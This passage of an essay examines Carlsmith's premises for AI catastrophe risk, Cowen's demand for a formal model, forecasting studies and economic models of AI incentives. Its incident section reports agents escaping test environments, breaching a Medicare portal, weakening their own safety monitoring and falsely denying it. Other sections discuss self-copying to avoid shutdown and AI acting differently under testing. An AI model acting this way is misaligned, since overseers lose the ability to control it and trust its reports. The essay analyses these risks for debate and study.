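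Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones. Only eight people rated the questions, and they made some of their forecasts very quickly, so the ranking is tentative. Still, much public discussion of AI forecasts concerns milestones that these superforecasters said would barely affect their view of the risk.

The 22-person study looked for early questions that would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if the answer was yes, and the worried group would worry a little less if it was no. But participants expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical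 pair from opposite sides.

The worried group's best questions were mostly about progress on alignment, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI systems would help create lethal technologies or try to gain power. Both groups said they would learn a lot from finding out whether their peers had changed their minds.

### Checking the premises against events

Carlsmith's premises concern what happens by 2070, but some of the evidence is already available. In 2021, he thought existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both, and he put the chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2030 at only about 20%.

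By late 2026 AI systems clearly met much of his definition. They could outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and they could plan and carry out long pieces of work. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased models. Strategic awareness is harder to judge, because current models can discuss what would happen if people tried to turn them off, but it is hard to establish how often they take this into account when they plan. The timelines premise is probably already true, or close to it, more than forty years before its deadline.

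Events have supported the incentives premise at least as strongly. Companies have put most of their effort into general-purpose models that can act as agents, rather than the collections of specialised systems Carlsmith thought they might rely on. Customers pay a great deal for these models. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing.

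The premises about timelines and incentives have largely come true. If both are now certain, Carlsmith's other four numbers multiply to 9.9%, nearly twice his original total, while the superforecasters' final medians for the same four multiply to only about 0.3%. That makes his estimate about 34 times theirs, up from about 25, because the superforecasters were already more confident than he was about the first two premises. Both sides should probably also revise the remaining numbers, since the early arrival of powerful AI leaves less time to solve alignment beforehand and more time for something to go wrong before 2070.

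There is some evidence for the premise about high-impact failures, but not on the scale it requires. Carlsmith warned in 2021 that a system might break out of its training environment and gain influence before anyone chose to deploy it. By December 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In October OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

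Carlsmith's threshold was a trillion dollars of damage, but Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. It is also unclear whether these agents were seeking power in Carlsmith's sense. OpenAI thought the agents that weakened its monitoring might only have been too persistent, though it had no satisfying explanation.

Carlsmith expected "a good number of warning shots" before any trillion-dollar failure, so small incidents fit both his account and those of his more optimistic reviewers, who thought people would learn from early accidents. How people respond will be better evidence than the incidents themselves. If similar failures become rarer as agents become more capable, that would favour the optimists. If they become more serious despite developers' efforts to prevent them, that would favour Carlsmith or the reviewers who were more worried than he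 was.

The same incidents are also relevant to the alignment premise, since the systems misbehaved even though their developers wanted them to be safe. But the premise compares how hard it is to build aligned and misaligned systems that look worth deploying. A list of failures isn't enough to judge that comparison, which also depends on how often agents behave well and whether developers can fix the causes of the failures.

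No event so far has tested the disempowerment premise, on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most. People have contained minor incidents, but that is weak evidence about whether they could recover from a trillion-dollar one caused by systems working against them. The catastrophe premise is even harder to test, because it is largely an ethical question, and an answer would be useful only if people reached it before losing control.

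## Whether the breakdowns met the demand

Carlsmith's report clearly does one of the four things Cowen asked for, which is to state its assumptions openly enough to dispute. Anyone who thinks the 5% is wrong can find the premise they reject and substitute their own probability, as the reviewers did. It is less clear whether the report is a mathematical model, whether anyone can test it against data, and whether its reviews count as scientific publication.

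### What an equation would add

Cowen's comparison with COVID shows what he thought was missing. The simplest epidemic models contain an equation like this one:

new infections per day = *b* × (infectious people) × (share of people still susceptible)

Here *b* is the number of people each infectious person would infect in a day if nobody were immune. If *b* is 0.3 and 100 people are infectious in a town with no immunity, the equation gives 30 new infections a day. Halving everyone's contacts halves *b* and gives 15. You can repeat the calculation for each later day and compare the resulting curve with the recorded cases.

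Carlsmith's formula has nothing like *b*. He thinks people would find it harder to correct failures if AI capabilities improved quickly, but speed isn't a variable in his calculation. To say what he would expect at twice the speed, he would have to estimate a new probability. The multiplication only ensures that the total follows from the six numbers. Bayesian networks connect the numbers, but a person still has to estimate how strong each connection is.

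Some of Cowen's critics said that suitable models already existed, naming Cotra's model of AI timelines, Tom Davidson's model of how fast AI might take off, and the economist Robin Hanson's earlier work on automation. Another commenter answered that none of these includes "and then the AI kills you". They end with AI transforming the economy. They can inform Carlsmith's timelines premise, and perhaps estimates of how much time people would have to react, but they don't cover alignment or disempowerment.

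One reader offered $300 for a model of a narrower question, how much more capable an AI system becomes for each additional unit of resources spent on improving it. The reader compared two feedback loops. In the video game Factorio, mining machines produce the ore for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover the ore patches. A compiler, the software that turns code into a runnable program, can also produce a faster version of itself, but the improvements soon run out. If each round of improvement adds 10%, performance doubles about every seven rounds, but if the gain halves each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement levels off at about 21%. A model that showed which curve AI research follows would help people estimate whether one system could get far ahead of everyone else, and they could start checking the model long before a takeover.

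### A model with equations and hidden assumptions

Cowen repeated his demand in June 2025, after titotal criticised the forecasts behind AI 2027, a scenario by a team that included Kokotajlo and Lifland. Those forecasts did have equations. They extrapolated the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and gave about 40% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last.

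titotal pointed out that this curve reaches infinity within a couple of years wherever it starts. To see why, suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time. Infinitely many doublings then take 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months. The starting point doesn't appear in this sum, so systems that can manage only a nanosecond of work today would reach infinity on the same date as systems that can manage an hour. titotal also found that a simple curve with three parameters fitted the historical data just as well but gave drastically different predictions.

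In Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), Cowen wrote that the episode vindicated his view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". The episode supports him more on peer review than on modelling, because the forecast was already a formal model, and its mathematics contained an assumption that most readers would never have noticed. Carlsmith's numbered premises are much easier to inspect. But the forecast's curve was written as an equation, so titotal could show that it behaved absurdly, which nobody can do with a bare 40%.

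*Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a reply to titotal and Cowen, objected that titotal was holding the forecasts to the standards of a physics model. It argued that people have to make decisions anyway, and that seeing other people's probabilities and reasons helps them. A commenter on the reply defended journals, arguing that an independent editor would have sought this kind of criticism before publication, whereas many people who read AI 2027 would never see titotal's post.

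### Reviews and journals

Carlsmith's reviewers criticized his report as referees would, but no editor could delay publication until he had answered them. The shorter version appeared in the Oxford collection that Thorstad co-edited. University presses normally consult outside readers, but no referee reports on the chapter appear to be public, so readers can't judge the reviews as Cowen had wanted.

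Economists have since published formal work on the subject in journals. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* appeared in *Economic Modelling* in 2026, after editors rejected it seven times without sending it to referees. Cowen had granted that journals can be closed or unfair, and this looks like an example. The paper concludes that current work on AI safety is "vastly insufficient" for the size of the risk. It comes closer than Carlsmith's report to the form Cowen asked for, but it doesn't derive a high risk, because its probabilities of catastrophe are guesses.

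### The philosopher's version of the request

In the spring of 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked for something different, a standard source for the case that advanced AI will bring ruin, preferably "laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* (JonathanErhardt, 2023) recounts that after an exchange with Yudkowsky on Twitter, Chalmers still couldn't see "how it all fits together into an argument".

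Chalmers didn't ask for equations or data. He needed to know which claims the conclusion depended on, so that he could decide which to reject. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* was written in reply and has five premises, all about AI that can reason about the hard sciences as well as people can:

1. Without breakthroughs in alignment, such systems will by default want to kill everyone if they can, unless they value human survival for its own sake.
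2. Without those breakthroughs, they won't value it.
3. Unless there are breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will make early systems powerful enough to kill everyone.
4. If such breakthroughs very probably won't come in time, and the first three premises are true, early systems will very probably kill everyone.
5. Such breakthroughs very probably won't come in time.

The post warns that people actually come to expect ruin by weighing many separate pieces of evidence, rather than through a neat deduction like this. It uses the premises to organise the discussion.

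These premises use "by default" and "very probably" where Carlsmith gives percentages, which makes them harder to assess together. Suppose someone gives the first, second, third and fifth premises a 90% chance each, assuming the earlier ones are true, and accepts the fourth as a rule for combining them. The chance that all four are true is then about 66%, which some people would call very probable and others wouldn't. With Carlsmith's percentages, a critic can see how much doubt about one premise would change the conclusion.

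In 2023, one commenter said you could show an analytic philosopher the report, or an argument by the researcher Katja Grace, and ask "which premise they deny". He then asked whether anyone was doing the same for economists.

Philosophers have worked with the argument in this way. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat power-seeking as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk and review the reasons for believing that AI would seek power. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* offers another set of premises, including that AI with bad goals will try to disempower humanity because doing so would be useful for many such goals. Thorstad's bank robbery example challenges this premise.

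But Carlsmith's version hasn't become the standard one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (November 2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, wrote that they wanted to engage with their critics but found "no standard argument to respond to". They considered Yudkowsky and Soares's book the closest thing to one. Their complaint is that the people worried about AI don't agree on one argument, and no breakdown could settle that alone. Soares and Carlsmith both expect AI to seek power, but they disagree about how to divide the argument into premises.

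### Attempts to satisfy Cowen

On the prediction site Manifold, people could bet on whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge by 15 October 2023 that somebody had developed an actual mathematical model of the risk. There is no sign that he did, and he repeated his original complaint in a June 2025 post.

Cowen received a simulation that its builder described in a comment under *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*. According to the comment, alignment in the simulation improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The builder thought it too simple to be strong evidence, and reported that Cowen agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence". That seems right, because a program written so that deception defeats oversight above some threshold will show a collapse when deception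 passes that threshold. To make it evidence, someone would have to measure how fast AI systems' ability to deceive and people's ability to oversee them are growing in the real world.

This reaction, which we know secondhand, suggests that equations alone wouldn't have satisfied Cowen. His one-line dismissal of Carlsmith's report is even less informative, because he didn't say what the report lacked and doesn't appear to have discussed it since.

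The calculator that Martin and colleagues released in August 2023 revived hopes of changing his mind. Brenton, in *All of Joe Brenton's Comments + Replies*, thought it might lead the Manifold market to resolve "yes". Martin argued that the calculator was plausibly a model of how the world is supposed to end, because each step assumes the one before and detailed models could supply some of the inputs. He thought it was a mistake to demand equations for the political steps. Physicists can model a nuclear explosion, but nobody has an equation for whether Iran's leaders will decide to build a bomb. People estimate the chance of a war over Taiwan by running war games and consulting experts. Equations described how COVID spread, but predicting the public's response took other methods.

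Another commenter doubted that this would persuade Cowen. He said that to an economist "models and survey results are different things", and that Cowen wanted to see the incentives of AI companies, AI systems and regulators, and what would follow from them.

Martin is right that political forecasts depend on judgement, but the alignment premise is mostly technical, and he had no equation for it either. He suggested an existing model for the first two premises and expert risk assessment for the later ones.

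A commenter under *Where's the foom?*, a 2023 post about the search for a model, gave a reason for this. The commenter argued that the physicists who worried in the 1940s that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere had the physics to calculate whether it would, but that no comparable science of intelligence exists. The post's author replied that the physicists hadn't needed a complete science of everything a bomb might do, and that people could at least model one central step of an AI catastrophe.

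### What economists' models derive

As a first step, Cowen had suggested on Marginal Revolution that if AI systems are risk-neutral, people might be able to get the best possible work out of them through contracts. The standard reasoning is that you can charge a risk-neutral agent a fixed fee for a project and let it keep whatever the project earns, so it bears the whole loss if it slacks. A risk-averse agent would dislike the gamble, so you would have to share the risk with it, and it would then work less hard. Cowen added that if AI systems did no useful work at all, people might stop investing in them.

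This reasoning assumes that the AI keeps to the contract. An AI safety researcher who blogs for sceptical economists built a model without that assumption. It starts from a textbook economy in which people own goods and trade them at market prices. One of the traders is a superintelligent AI, which can kill everyone else before trading begins and take what they own. Let *k* be 1 if it does this and 0 if it doesn't:

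AI's budget = (1 − *k*) × (value of its own goods) + *k* × (value of everyone's goods)

The model assumes that the AI always prefers more of every good, so there is always an equilibrium in which it kills everyone. No other equilibrium is better for the AI, because killing everyone gets it all the goods in the economy and trade could never get it more.

The researcher admitted that adding *k* felt "almost like cheating", and the model does assume most of what is in dispute. It assumes that the AI can't fail and that people produce nothing it would lose by killing them. If an attack could fail and the AI would then lose everything, an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount and owns 60% of them would attack only if its chance of success were above 60%. If it owned 1%, a chance above 1% would be enough. A risk-averse AI would be more cautious. For example, if it valued resources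 by their square root and owned 1% of them, it would need a chance of at least 10%.

In this version, giving AI systems a larger share of the economy makes an attack less attractive to them, though in reality it might make an attack more likely to succeed. Adding production to the model could also change the result, because an AI might gain more from trading with people every year than from taking their possessions once. But it would lose that reason to spare them if it could use their land and energy more productively than they do. Carlsmith's probabilities don't lead to conclusions like these.

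The researcher expected critics to object that AI won't be able to kill everyone, that developers will give it safe goals, or that it won't pursue goals in the way the model assumes. These objections correspond roughly to Carlsmith's premises about disempowerment and alignment and to his requirement that the systems make plans. The model derives the motive for an attack and leaves the other disputed steps as assumptions.

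Professional economists have begun to study the motive too. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that earlier economic work assumed a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Jones's estimate that averting catastrophe is worth at least 1% of GDP a year, for example, relies on this assumption. The article instead models the AI's incentives to help or harm people. Economists can also derive results about how people respond to the danger. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner argue that acknowledging a risk of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it.

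*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) has more of what Cowen wanted in a model. It models agreements to restrain AI development, with computing power doubling every six months and research capacity every twelve. In its main scenario, AI takes off rapidly over 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the government caps the risk each company may take, as judged by outside assessors, the chance falls to 40%. But both percentages come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the paper chooses the model's parameters to match them. It says they aren't estimates of the risk, and also reports results for a 25% chance. Its equations can show how a delay or a faster rival would change the risk, but only after someone supplies a starting level.

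### The comparison with nuclear plants

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants also multiply conditional probabilities. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and each of two emergency pumps fails to start one time in a hundred. If the pumps fail independently, the pipe breaks and both pumps fail once in ten million years. If the second pump fails one time in ten when the first has failed, perhaps because the same crew maintained both badly, this happens once in a million years. Carlsmith's calculation has the same form, and engineers who ignore shared causes make the same mistake as the forecasters Yudkowsky criticised.

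The numbers come from different sources. Nuclear plants regularly test their emergency pumps, so engineers can count the failures. They can also use physics to calculate how quickly the fuel will overheat without cooling. They still need judgement for some steps, such as predicting how operators will behave in a new kind of accident. But there have been real meltdowns, including those at Chernobyl and Fukushima, so engineers can at least notice if their overall estimates are wildly wrong.

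AI developers can also collect failure rates, by counting how often a system breaks its rules in tests. These records would improve estimates of the alignment premise, but they are harder to interpret than a pump's because an AI system may behave better when it is being tested. Carlsmith worries mainly about a system that behaves well until misbehaving becomes worthwhile, and such a system would produce the same clean test record as a safe one.

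Engineering methods can still help analysts take more care over what a breakdown leaves out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyses AI catastrophe in terms of failure modes, and gives a separate term to existential outcomes that don't involve the civilisation-scale catastrophe it specifies, such as a gradual and permanent loss of power. Under its method, an analyst may drop this term, which Carlsmith's formula lacks, only by explicitly assuming it to be zero.

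### Does a list of credences count as a model?

The strongest argument that Carlsmith met the demand in substance is that he gave people everything they need to start the argument Cowen wanted to have. Readers can accept or reject his premises one at a time and see how much each disagreement matters. It may be impossible to supply more than that. One of Cowen's critics imagined asking someone ten million years ago for a mathematical model, testable against data, of the danger that the descendants of chimpanzees posed to the descendants of ground sloths. The two lived on different continents, and there was no trend to extrapolate. Any warning would have had to include a speculative story about the invention of weapons, and it would have been right to take that story seriously.

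Another commenter went further and said that modelling AI risk at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge", worse than having no mathematics. If so, the lack of a model reflects how little people know about AI and is very weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

The case against is that a model should limit what its author can conclude, and Carlsmith's premises do not. Someone who dislikes the number of deaths in an epidemic model can change the rate of transmission, but that also changes the predicted date of the peak, and the new date may contradict hospital records. When Carlsmith decided that 8% was too low an estimate of the risk once APS systems are feasible, he could raise it without making any of his other predictions less accurate. Someone can reach any total between 0 and 100% by choosing the right six numbers, and Thorstad and Soares, using the same argument, reached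 totals that differed by a factor of more than three million.

Early epidemic models also disagree widely because nobody yet knows how easily a new virus spreads, but their users can expect the range of estimates to narrow within weeks as cases accumulate. Five years of evidence have narrowed the range for the timelines and incentives premises of Carlsmith's argument, but there is still no agreed measurement that would force anyone to change their probability for the alignment or disempowerment premises.
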